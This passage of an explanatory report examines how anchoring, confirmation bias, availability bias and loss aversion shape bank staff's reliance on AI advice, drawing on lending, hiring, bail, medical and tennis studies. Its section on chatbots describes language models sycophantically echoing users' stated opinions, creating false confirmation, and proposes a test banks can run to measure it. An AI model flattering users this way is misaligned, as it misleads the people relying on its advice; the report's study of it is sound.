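That summer, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them the fair AI, 477 the discriminatory AI and 460 no AI. Everyone first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. For each applicant, the screen showed an overall grade and a grade for every characteristic the AI used. Bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned, and recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen workers had completed.

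Reviewers made little use of either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, reviewers chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

This cost them money:

| | Lending: units returned per 100 lent | | Hiring: sums completed | |
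|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Reviewers' choices | AI's choices | Reviewers' choices | AI's choices |
| No AI | 109.1 | n/a | 59.1 | n/a |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without an AI, reviewers did about as well as chance, and having an AI did not improve their choices. Both AIs would have done better alone, so the main problem for accuracy was under-reliance.

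The AI still affected who got the loans and jobs. Reviewers without an AI tended to favour women, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that this bias against men disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. In the longer report, the reversal occurs mainly among male reviewers.

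The discriminatory AI also made reviewers less likely to choose Italian applicants. The change was largest among Italian reviewers, who had shown no bias against Italians without the AI. The fair AI did not remove German reviewers' preference for Germans.

A bank should not use the gender results as an estimate for its own lending. Bankers who worked without an AI showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, so the overall preference for women came largely from recruiters. The loans were also very small, and reviewers had six facts about each applicant instead of a credit file.

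### Did reviewers follow the AI or ignore it?

The Joint Research Centre has described this experiment in two ways that are hard to reconcile at first. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an article from the team that ran the study, says that reviewers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead stresses that reviewers were equally likely to follow either AI.

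Both statements are accurate. Reviewers ignored most of the advice compared with someone who always followed it, and they ignored the fair and the discriminatory AI about equally. The discriminatory AI's influence was small, but it could still shift outcomes because it always pushed in the same direction.

A reviewer can follow AI advice more often when it matches her preference without having confirmation bias. Suppose she would choose the German applicant in 60% of German-Italian pairs without an AI, and a recommendation makes her 5 percentage points more likely to choose the applicant it favours. She will follow the AI 65% of the time when it recommends the German and 45% of the time when it recommends the Italian, even though the advice influenced her equally in both cases. If she had confirmation bias, the advice might move her by 10 points when it favoured the German and not at all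 when it favoured the Italian, so she would follow it 70% and 40% of the time. Researchers could not tell the two explanations apart without knowing the 60% baseline.

The group without an AI supplies that baseline. The discriminatory AI always favoured Germans, so confirmation bias should have made it influence reviewers who preferred Germans more than those who preferred Italians. Stated preferences would then have mattered more with that AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues found that, in most comparisons, stated preferences mattered about as much with the fair AI or the discriminatory AI as with no AI. Reviewers still followed their own preferences, and the AI's recommendations shifted their choices slightly.

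The results are less clear when reviewers are compared by their own gender and nationality. The discriminatory AI moved male reviewers further toward male applicants than it moved female reviewers, as confirmation bias would predict. But it also moved Italian reviewers further against Italian applicants than it moved German reviewers, which is the opposite of what one would expect, although another passage in the experiment's report reverses the nationality result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers' prejudices persist when they use an AI, but weak evidence that they give extra weight to advice they agree with.

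Reviewers do not always make so little use of the AI. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade publication HCAMag, describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States received simulated AI recommendations while screening applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate. The experiments differed in country, type of bias and what people saw about each applicant, and any of these differences could explain the contrasting results.

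### What the professionals said afterwards

The Joint Research Centre team then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered, and held group discussions with seven of them. The interviews suggest that the professionals had several reasons besides confirmation bias for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

Many participants believed they could judge an individual case better than the AI, especially from an interview. One banking participant said staff could depart from a system's risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify the decision. That is a good reason to disagree with the system if the conversation produced new information. The experiment included no conversations, so reviewers who trusted their ability to read people had no chance to use it.

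Participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. A reviewer who thinks this way may follow the AI because she believes the bank wants her to, regardless of her own initial view.

Some participants wanted explanations from the AI partly for reassurance about decisions they had already made. This resembles confirmation bias, and it suggests that a bank should not take a request for explanations as proof that staff want to check the tool. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Without feedback, a reviewer has little way of learning whether she was right to disagree with the AI.

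Reviewers' accounts of their own behaviour were a poor measure of it. Those who said after the main experiment that they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Reviewers also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite having read that one of them could lead them to discriminate.

### Clinicians, police officers and civil servants

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and assessments from a mock AI system. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept the system's recommendations when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when its recommendations differed from their own judgement.

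The trust result is more informative than the acceptance result, because a clinician who ignored the system would have no reason to trust it more in one case than another. But some extra trust in advice that agrees with the clinician's own judgement is justified. The scepticism of self-described experts would also be reasonable if they were more accurate. A bank could check this by comparing how often its senior and junior staff are right when they reject the AI's advice.

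In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The same caution about interpreting acceptance applies here. Selten and colleagues point out that officers who stick to their own judgement can correct a faulty AI, but even a fair AI will then do little to correct the officers' own mistakes.

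Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose work Gaudeul and colleagues build on, used a stronger design to study selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They gave members of the public a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

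A second experiment repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The advice was the same for each background, so its quality cannot explain the difference. The effect was no larger for algorithmic advice than for human advice, which suggests that it comes from the stereotype and is not specific to AI.

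When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, the selective adherence did not appear. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the civil servants may have differed from the public in other ways. Bank staff are more comparable to civil servants than to the public, so the result gives some reason to hope that trained staff can avoid the problem.

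People can also accept most of the advice that contradicts their own judgment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed images of ears before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they adopted the AI's in 79% of those. Otology professors did so 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. Clinicians were right 96% of the time when they adopted the AI's diagnosis and 32% of the time when they rejected it.

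This does not rule out confirmation bias, because if an AI is accurate enough, even clinicians who give too little weight to advice they disagree with will usually accept it. But it shows that professionals do not generally reject advice they dislike, and that harmful refusals may be a small share of all disagreements.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Unlike a credit score, which is the same for every officer, a chatbot's answer depends on the question asked, and the question often reveals what the officer thinks. Language models tend to agree with the views users express, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An officer can therefore mistake their own opinion, repeated by the chatbot, for independent advice.

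Suppose a chatbot that hasn't been given the officer's opinion would support a correct decision 95% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If she is 70% sure of her decision, the chatbot's agreement should make her 92% sure. Now suppose that giving the chatbot her opinion first raises its support for wrong decisions to 80%. Its agreement should then make her only 73% sure. If she still treats the agreement as independent and feels 92% sure, she is experiencing false confirmation, in which an AI's agreement makes a mistaken judgement look sounder than it is.

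The officer can also keep asking the chatbot until she gets an answer she likes. If it has a 20% chance of supporting a wrong decision each time and the answers are independent, three attempts give her a 49% chance of at least one favourable answer. The real figure will differ because answers to similar questions are rarely independent. If the case file keeps only the last answer, an auditor will see only that the AI agreed with her. She may not be trying to deceive anyone, since it is natural to think after an unwelcome answer that the question was badly put.

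Even a chatbot that is not sycophantic can give a one-sided answer if the question is one-sided. If a loan officer asks for the strengths of a furniture business, the chatbot may list them accurately, and she may then wrongly take a long list to mean that the case for lending is strong. Asking for reasons not to lend would show her different facts.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a pathology study that did not use a chatbot. *When two wrongs don't make a right* used the same tumour-cell task and the same number of experts as Rosbach and colleagues' anchoring study, so the two papers should not count as fully independent evidence. When the AI's figure matched an expert's flawed first estimate, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the AI's. Some of this link may be arithmetic, because an expert who ignores the AI stays near her first estimate and therefore near any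 AI figure that matches it. Time pressure appeared to weaken the link, whereas in the anchoring study it increased the weight experts gave to the AI's figure.

None of these experiments measured how much an agreeable chatbot changes a lending or investment decision, but a bank can measure how agreeable its own chatbot is. It can submit the same closed file in three new conversations, once with no opinion attached, once with a note that the officer favours a limit of £40,000, and once with a note that she favours £60,000. Repeating this over many files would show how much the officer's opinion changes the suggested limit. If the suggested limit is on average £10,000 higher with the second note than with the first, it has moved by half of the £20,000 difference between the officer's stated preferences.

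### Signs in case files

The most visible sign is that advice which disagrees with the reviewer gets nearly all the scrutiny. A bank can look for it if it records first judgements, or if it has a reasonable substitute such as a relationship manager's note written before the AI ran. It can then compare how many source documents reviewers opened when the AI agreed and when it disagreed, and have other staff decide a sample of both kinds of file again without the AI. The results for 1,000 files might look like this:

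| | AI agreed with first view | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 800 | 200 |
| Typical number of source documents opened | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 (5%) | 16 (8%) |

Disagreements have a higher error rate, so reviewers are right to check them more closely, but 40 of the 56 wrong decisions are in files that hardly anyone checked. The middle-ear study gives a real example of harm outside the disagreements. Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases their first diagnosis had matched the AI's. Monitoring only the disagreements would have missed most of these changes.

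The bank should check its forms before attributing longer notes on disagreements to confirmation bias. If the system requires a written justification for an override but only a click for an acceptance, the notes will differ in length whatever reviewers think. In an experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when correcting one meant extra work. They also found that people who had expressed scepticism of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who had favoured it. However, more than half of the suggestions in that comparison were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage, and the same attitude could do harm with an accurate tool.

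Confirmation bias is harder to rule out when an officer applies uneven standards of evidence. For example, she may reject an AI recommendation to decline an application because the latest bank statement is missing, then accept a recommendation to approve another application with the same gap. One such pair proves little, since the files will differ in other ways. But if she objects to missing documents in 30 of 40 files where the AI disagreed with her, and in only 2 of 40 similar files where it agreed, she is probably using the gap as an excuse to reject the AI's advice.

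The direction of overrides can reveal a preference too. For customers she knows, a reviewer might override many of the AI's declines but almost none of its approvals. She may have information the tool lacks, and loan officers' disagreements with AI are sometimes useful, so the bank should compare the performance of those loans with that of similar loans on which she followed the AI. It should also compare overrides across applicants' gender and nationality where the law lets it hold that information. Testing only the model for discrimination is not enough, because the Joint Research Centre found that reviewers with a fair AI still chose according to their own preferences.

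A bank that keeps whole chatbot conversations can use officers' questions to see whether they stated their preferred answer before asking for advice, and whether they stopped asking once the chatbot gave that answer.

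## Availability bias after memorable errors and losses

Few reviewers keep a tally of how often an AI tool has been wrong. A loan officer deciding how far to trust the tool thinks back over her past cases, and her answer depends on which ones she remembers. This usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But recent, dramatic and costly events are also easy to recall, even when they are rare, which can lead people to overestimate how often they happen. This error is called availability bias.

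Availability bias can lead staff to discount a good AI system after a vivid mistake. It can also make errors seem impossible after a long run without visible ones.

### One failure in 500 files

Suppose an AI tool's approve-or-decline recommendations are wrong in 2% of cases. An officer has worked through 500 files with it, so it has been wrong about ten times. One of those errors was recommending approval for a haulage firm that collapsed four months later, costing the bank £180,000. When she wonders how reliable the tool is, she recalls eight files, and the haulage firm's is the only error among them. The error rate therefore feels like one in eight, about six times the true figure.

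That gap can change her decisions. Suppose the tool recommends approving a loan, but her own reading of the accounts favours declining by 9 to 1. If her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, the true error rate gives odds of 49 to 9 that the tool is right, a probability of 84%, so she should approve. With the error rate she perceives, the odds are 7 to 9, or 44%, so she declines.

A staff member who has seen ten errors in 500 files should raise her estimate of the tool's error rate only slightly after an eleventh, from 2% to 2.2%. A new colleague who knows only the vendor's claim of 2% could reasonably change his estimate much more. The size of the loss may be a good reason to check large loans more carefully, but it does not make the tool wrong more often.

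Now suppose another colleague has handled 60 files and knows of no errors. At a 2% error rate, 60 files would contain no errors 30% of the time by chance, and he can't rule out a rate of nearly 5%. In lending, he can't be sure the files were free of errors, because some of the loans may still default.

### People who saw an algorithm err

The best-known evidence on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes comes from the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people predicted MBA students' performance from application data. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

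People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own results did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. The pattern held when people chose between the model and another person, and when they ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

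Availability bias would explain this if people remembered the model's mistakes so easily that they thought it was worse than it was. One result, from an airline study with 1,036 participants, fits this explanation. People who had seen only the model's results rated its chance of making a "really bad estimate" at 4.41 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.78 among those who had seen no results.

Other results fit less well. In the first study, a prediction earned a bonus if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth:

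| | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate, after seeing neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimated success rate, after seeing both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual success rate | about 18% | about 14% |

Seeing the model's mistakes made people's estimates of its performance more accurate, but those estimates were still too high. Most people bet on themselves even though, on average, they thought the model performed better than they did. Overestimating how often the model failed cannot explain that choice.

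Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer another explanation. In seven studies, they found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Consumers avoided the advice less when they were told that an algorithm could learn. Their assumption is about the algorithm's future performance and has little to do with memory. It may be correct for a credit model that stays the same between annual updates.

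The original studies also forced an all-or-nothing choice, which loan officers rarely face. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 paper by the same researchers, reports the experiment whose data Collins reused. In that experiment, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts.

### The closest tests of availability

Few studies directly test availability bias in the use of AI advice, and most of the evidence is consistent with the bias but does not establish it. A good test would keep the AI's error rate the same for all participants, make its errors more memorable for some of them, and then ask everyone how often it was wrong.

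The closest study is *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025). Its 364 participants played military operators or social-media moderators and saw an AI classify 14 images. For most of them, the AI raised one false alarm, either mild or severe, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe false alarm came last and 3.35 when a mild one did, although the AI was right on 13 of 14 images in both cases.

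This would be expected if people judge an AI by the error they recall most easily. But participants rated their trust rather than estimating an error rate, and it is reasonable to trust a tool less if its mistakes are worse. Comparisons between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting. The effect of timing is also disputed. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of another project on AI errors, reports that early mistakes damage trust more than late ones.

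Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, used availability to predict that trust would recover as an error became harder to remember. They asked 87 people to forecast river levels over ten rounds with advice from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". Both gave identical advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good afterwards. After the bad forecast, the weight people gave the advice did not fall more for the algorithm than for the expert. By the tenth round, that weight had risen by about 0.3 more for the algorithm.

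Forgetting is one possible reason, but participants also saw nine good forecasts, which would justify more trust even if they remembered the error. The experiment did not test what participants remembered, and none of them received good advice throughout, so it cannot show how much the first error reduced trust.

An experiment from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) gives better evidence that an error can have a lasting effect on trust. Participants rated a language model's answers to trivia questions. Their trust fell immediately after an error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Trust recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable the answers were, so the old error seems to have kept lowering people's trust even while they accepted that the new answers were good.

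Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found a similar drop with simulated financial advice. A single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust. An explanation afterwards restored trust, sometimes to above its starting level. Trust fell more sharply and recovered more strongly among people with more financial knowledge. Banks should be careful with this remedy, since a good explanation may restore trust in a tool that nobody has fixed.

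The strongest field evidence on availability comes from medicine and does not involve AI. In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly (2021) found that doctors tested more patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after a recent patient turned out to have one. According to UCLA Health, the data covered 7,400 doctors and 417,000 patients with shortness of breath at 104 hospitals. One patient's clot is almost no evidence about whether the next patient has one, so memory is a more convincing explanation here than in the AI experiments.

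### When no mistakes are visible

People often trust an AI until they see evidence against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

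When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one. Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw mistakes.

This matches the second direction of availability bias, in which errors seem unlikely because none come to mind. The participants had no errors to recall because nobody had told them about any, and the questions were too hard for them to easily spot errors themselves. Bank reviewers who never learn how their cases turned out are in much the same position.

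### Salient signals at a Chinese lender

Some facts in a loan file are also more striking than others. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 small-business loans that a large Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender assigned applicants to loan officers at random. The interest rate was fixed, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. Liu could see all the recorded information that the officers saw.

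In a machine-learning model trained on the same information, 147 variables helped predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Liu estimates that reallocating larger loans to the borrowers the model rated safer would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

Officers also overreacted to striking bad news in the accounts, such as a very large negative figure, and lent those borrowers too little. Such news appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't, so it raises the odds of default, but only by a factor of about 1.8. If 10% of all borrowers default, about 16% of those with such news in their files will default.

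Liu attributes the overreaction to representativeness, judging borrowers by how closely they resemble a typical bad borrower. For availability to be the cause, the figure would have to bring past defaults to mind, and the loan data cannot show whether it did. The lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers at the time, so the study describes how officers read files themselves, not how they treat AI advice. Still, it suggests that officers might wrongly override a good model by giving too much weight to a single alarming number that the model has already taken into account.

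Telling officers to ignore such numbers could do harm, however. Liu found that officers gathered more information after seeing one, mainly by phoning the borrower, and that this information helped predict repayment. It would be better to have officers call the borrower after seeing such a number, and then make sure the number isn't counted twice.

### Fraud alerts and base-rate neglect

Fraud investigators are also prone to base-rate neglect, a related error in which they give too little weight to how common fraud is when judging a particular case. They can make this error even when they know the correct rate, whereas availability bias gives them the wrong idea of how common fraud is.

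Suppose 10 of every 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |

Only 8 of the 108 alerts, or about 7%, are real. An investigator who hears that the system "catches 80% of fraud" may ignore how rare fraud is and treat each alert as 80% likely to be fraud. Von Felten and colleagues describe the same mistake in breast-cancer screening, where doctors sometimes confuse the share of cancers that a test detects with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

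Availability bias can make the investigator too suspicious or not suspicious enough. If she closed an alert last month that turned out to be a £200,000 fraud, similar payments may now look far more suspicious than they are. But there is a 21% chance that her next 20 alerts will all be false, and after a few such runs she may stop expecting a real one.

The AI's training data can add to the problem. Von Felten and colleagues had participants diagnose fictitious patients with advice from one of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of colds, flu and dengue fever, and the other on data that was about 90% dengue. They chose cases so that each model was right half the time. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. Even so, advice from the dengue-heavy model roughly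 doubled the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold.

Participants therefore rejected much of the skewed model's good advice while still adopting some of its skew. The 12% figure probably overstates their mistake. They had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, but it was common among the patients they saw, so anyone who applied the stated base rate correctly would have rejected some correct diagnoses. The sample was also small.

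Fraud models can have a similar skew, because developers often add extra fraud cases to the training data to make up for their rarity. If they don't correct the model's scores afterwards, the model will overstate the chance of fraud. The experiment suggests that investigators could then dismiss some genuine alerts and become too suspicious of ordinary payments.

### Signs in override records

The clearest sign of availability bias is an override rate that jumps after a well-publicised failure and then drifts back, while the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 files throughout the year, and in early March staff learn that it recommended a large loan to a sham company:

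| | Overrides per 1,000 files | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| March | 110 | 14 | 96 |
| April | 70 | 13 | 57 |
| June | 32 | 12 | 20 |

The 80 extra overrides in March caught two errors and rejected 78 correct recommendations. They could be worthwhile if missing an error costs at least 39 times as much as rejecting a correct recommendation. But then staff should have kept overriding as often in June, when the error rate and the costs were the same.

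The bank should first rule out simpler causes. Managers may have told staff to be stricter in March and later relaxed the instruction, or the mix of applications may have changed. Staff may also have had good reason to suspect a wider fault, checked more files and regained confidence when they found none. That kind of learning depends on how many files an officer has checked since the failure, while forgetting depends mainly on how much time has passed. If officers who handled very few files in the meantime return to their old override rate as quickly as busy ones, forgetting is the more likely explanation.

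Individual losses offer a cleaner comparison because they happen to different officers on different dates. Following Ly's approach, a bank could plot each officer's overrides against the number of days since a loan she approved on the AI's advice went bad. A rise in overrides that appears only among officers who had such a loss, and fades within weeks, is hard to attribute to a change in policy or in the model.

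## Loss aversion when overruling the AI

Loss aversion can lead a reviewer to a wrong decision even when her beliefs about the case are accurate, because it changes how much she minds each possible mistake. Anchoring, confirmation bias and availability bias can all distort the beliefs themselves.

One officer in the furniture-maker example approved a limit she doubted because she feared being blamed for losing the customer. Her fear may be a sensible response to how her bank treats mistakes. Loss aversion, by contrast, would make her reluctant to overrule the AI even if nobody checked her work. The two causes need different remedies, though the bank's records could look the same in both cases.

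### How prospect theory weighs losses

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. In a simple version, the value of an outcome x, measured from a reference point such as the status quo, is

v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = λx for a loss

where λ (lambda) is the weight on losses. It is above 1 for anyone who is loss averse. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate, based on choices between gambles, was 2.25. Someone with that weight would refuse a coin toss that could lose £100 unless it could also win at least £225. The full theory also covers how people misjudge probabilities and how each extra pound matters less as the sums grow.

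The reference point determines what counts as a loss. A £3,000 bonus is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected £5,000.

### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models what happens when an AI's recommendation becomes the reference point. In the model, a person chooses between a risky action, such as approving a loan, and a safe one, such as declining it. Approving a bad loan and declining a good one both cost the organisation money. If she makes either mistake by going against the AI's recommendation, she also suffers an extra loss herself.

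Prospect theory gives one reason why a mistake weighs more on an officer when she makes it by overruling the AI. She judges her result against the one the AI's advice would have produced, so following the advice brings neither a gain nor a loss. If she overrules it and does worse, she counts the shortfall as a loss and multiplies it by λ, the loss-aversion coefficient. The extra weight is therefore λ − 1 times the ordinary weight of the mistake.

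Suppose a loan earns the bank £10,000 if the borrower repays and loses £60,000 if the borrower defaults, and the officer puts the chance of default at 8%. On average, approving it is worth

0.92 × £10,000 − 0.08 × £60,000 = £9,200 − £4,800 = £4,400

so she should approve. But if the AI recommends declining and her λ is 2.25, the possible loss counts as £135,000. To her, approving is now worth

£9,200 − 0.08 × £135,000 = £9,200 − £10,800 = −£1,600

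so she declines. Had the AI recommended approval, she would have approved.

Her estimate is 8% in both cases, after taking the AI's advice into account. For example, one file might have strong accounts and a recommendation to decline, while the other has weaker accounts and a recommendation to approve. Anchoring would have changed the estimate itself.

When the AI recommends declining, she approves only if the chance of default is below

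profit / (profit + λ × loss)

When the AI recommends approval, she fears losing £10,000 of profit by turning away a good borrower, so λ multiplies the profit instead.

| | Officer approves if the chance of default is below |
|---|---|
| No extra weight on losses | 14.3% |
| λ = 2.25, AI recommends declining | 6.9% |
| λ = 2.25, AI recommends approving | 27.3% |

Whenever she puts the risk between 6.9% and 27.3%, she follows the AI's recommendation. At 20%, she would approve a loan the AI recommended, even though such a loan loses the bank £4,000 on average.

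McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra penalty for wrongly overruling an AI grows, people follow its recommendations more, until they overrule it only when they are sure of the right answer. A recommendation can then be worse than none, so they suggest withholding some. For example, an AI might recommend declining 50 of 100 loans like this one, chosen at random, and approving the rest. The officer knows the advice is worthless, so she still puts the risk at 8% on every file. But she follows the advice anyway and approves only 50 loans, and the bank earns £220,000 instead of £440,000.

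These losses arise because the officer's own estimate is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. If an officer tends to estimate the risk at 8% when it is really 20%, her reluctance to overrule a recommendation to decline saves the bank £4,000 per loan.

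### Bail judges in Kentucky

The courts also provide good field evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. A checklist algorithm gave the defendant a low, moderate or high rating for the risk of missing court or being arrested again.

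In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the algorithm calculated risk the same way as before. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend among high-risk ones. Judges already had access to the risk ratings, so the recommendations should have made no difference if they only conveyed information.

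Some of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without an algorithm.

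Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gives judges cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. A mistake therefore feels less bad to the judge when it follows the recommendation, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it feels worse when it goes against the recommendation. The difference matters in lending because cover could make officers more willing to take risks than they would be without an AI. If the AI's approval made a default feel half as bad, the officer in the loan example would approve at any risk up to 25%, instead of 14.3%.

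The Kentucky evidence is stronger on the size of the effect than on its cause. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and judges may have done what it asked. A bank's AI tool has no such legal authority. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Albright concludes more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", and does not say that this cost is liability.

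### Fear of blame or loss aversion?

In the loan example, a λ of 2.25 makes a default that follows an override feel £75,000 worse. An officer with no loss aversion would make the same choice if she dreaded the resulting inquiry as much as a further £75,000 loss to the bank. Training her to recognise loss aversion would achieve little, since she may be right to dread the inquiry, and the bank would instead have to change how it evaluates staff.

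McLaughlin and Spiess treat such scrutiny as a second reason for the extra penalty in their model. They point out that a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm recommended that person. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, similarly describes judges using risk scores to manage their own legitimacy.

Varying how much scrutiny people face can help separate loss aversion from fear of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. A stable dislike of losses would not change with the election calendar, so this points to fear of blame. The extra compliance made little difference to how often defendants reoffended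 or missed court.

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls, using the Hawk-Eye camera system to check where the ball had landed. Officials still made each call before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so it could not have influenced their beliefs about where the ball landed. A wrong "out" call was more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call, because it had already stopped play and the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

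Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 tennis matches played before Hawk-Eye review was introduced with 589 played after. Under review, the rate of wrong "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, and the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in. Officials had shifted toward the mistake that was less unpleasant for them to make, with no sign that their overall accuracy had fallen. The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, which weakens the comparison, but officials also adjusted within matches, becoming less likely to repeat the type of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed. The result shows that the consequences of a mistake affect judgement, though it cannot separate embarrassment from loss aversion.

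A bank could also compare loans of different sizes. Loss aversion multiplies the whole loss, so the risk an officer will accept stays the same if profit and loss grow in proportion. A fixed penalty, such as a formal inquiry after any default that follows an override, weighs more heavily on small loans:

| Profit if repaid | Loss on default | Highest risk accepted, λ = 2.25 | Highest risk accepted, fixed penalty worth £75,000 |
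|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £30,000 | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| £10,000 | £60,000 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| £20,000 | £120,000 | 6.9% | 9.3% |

This comparison would be less useful in a bank that investigates large losses more harshly, because the penalty would then also grow with the size of the loan.

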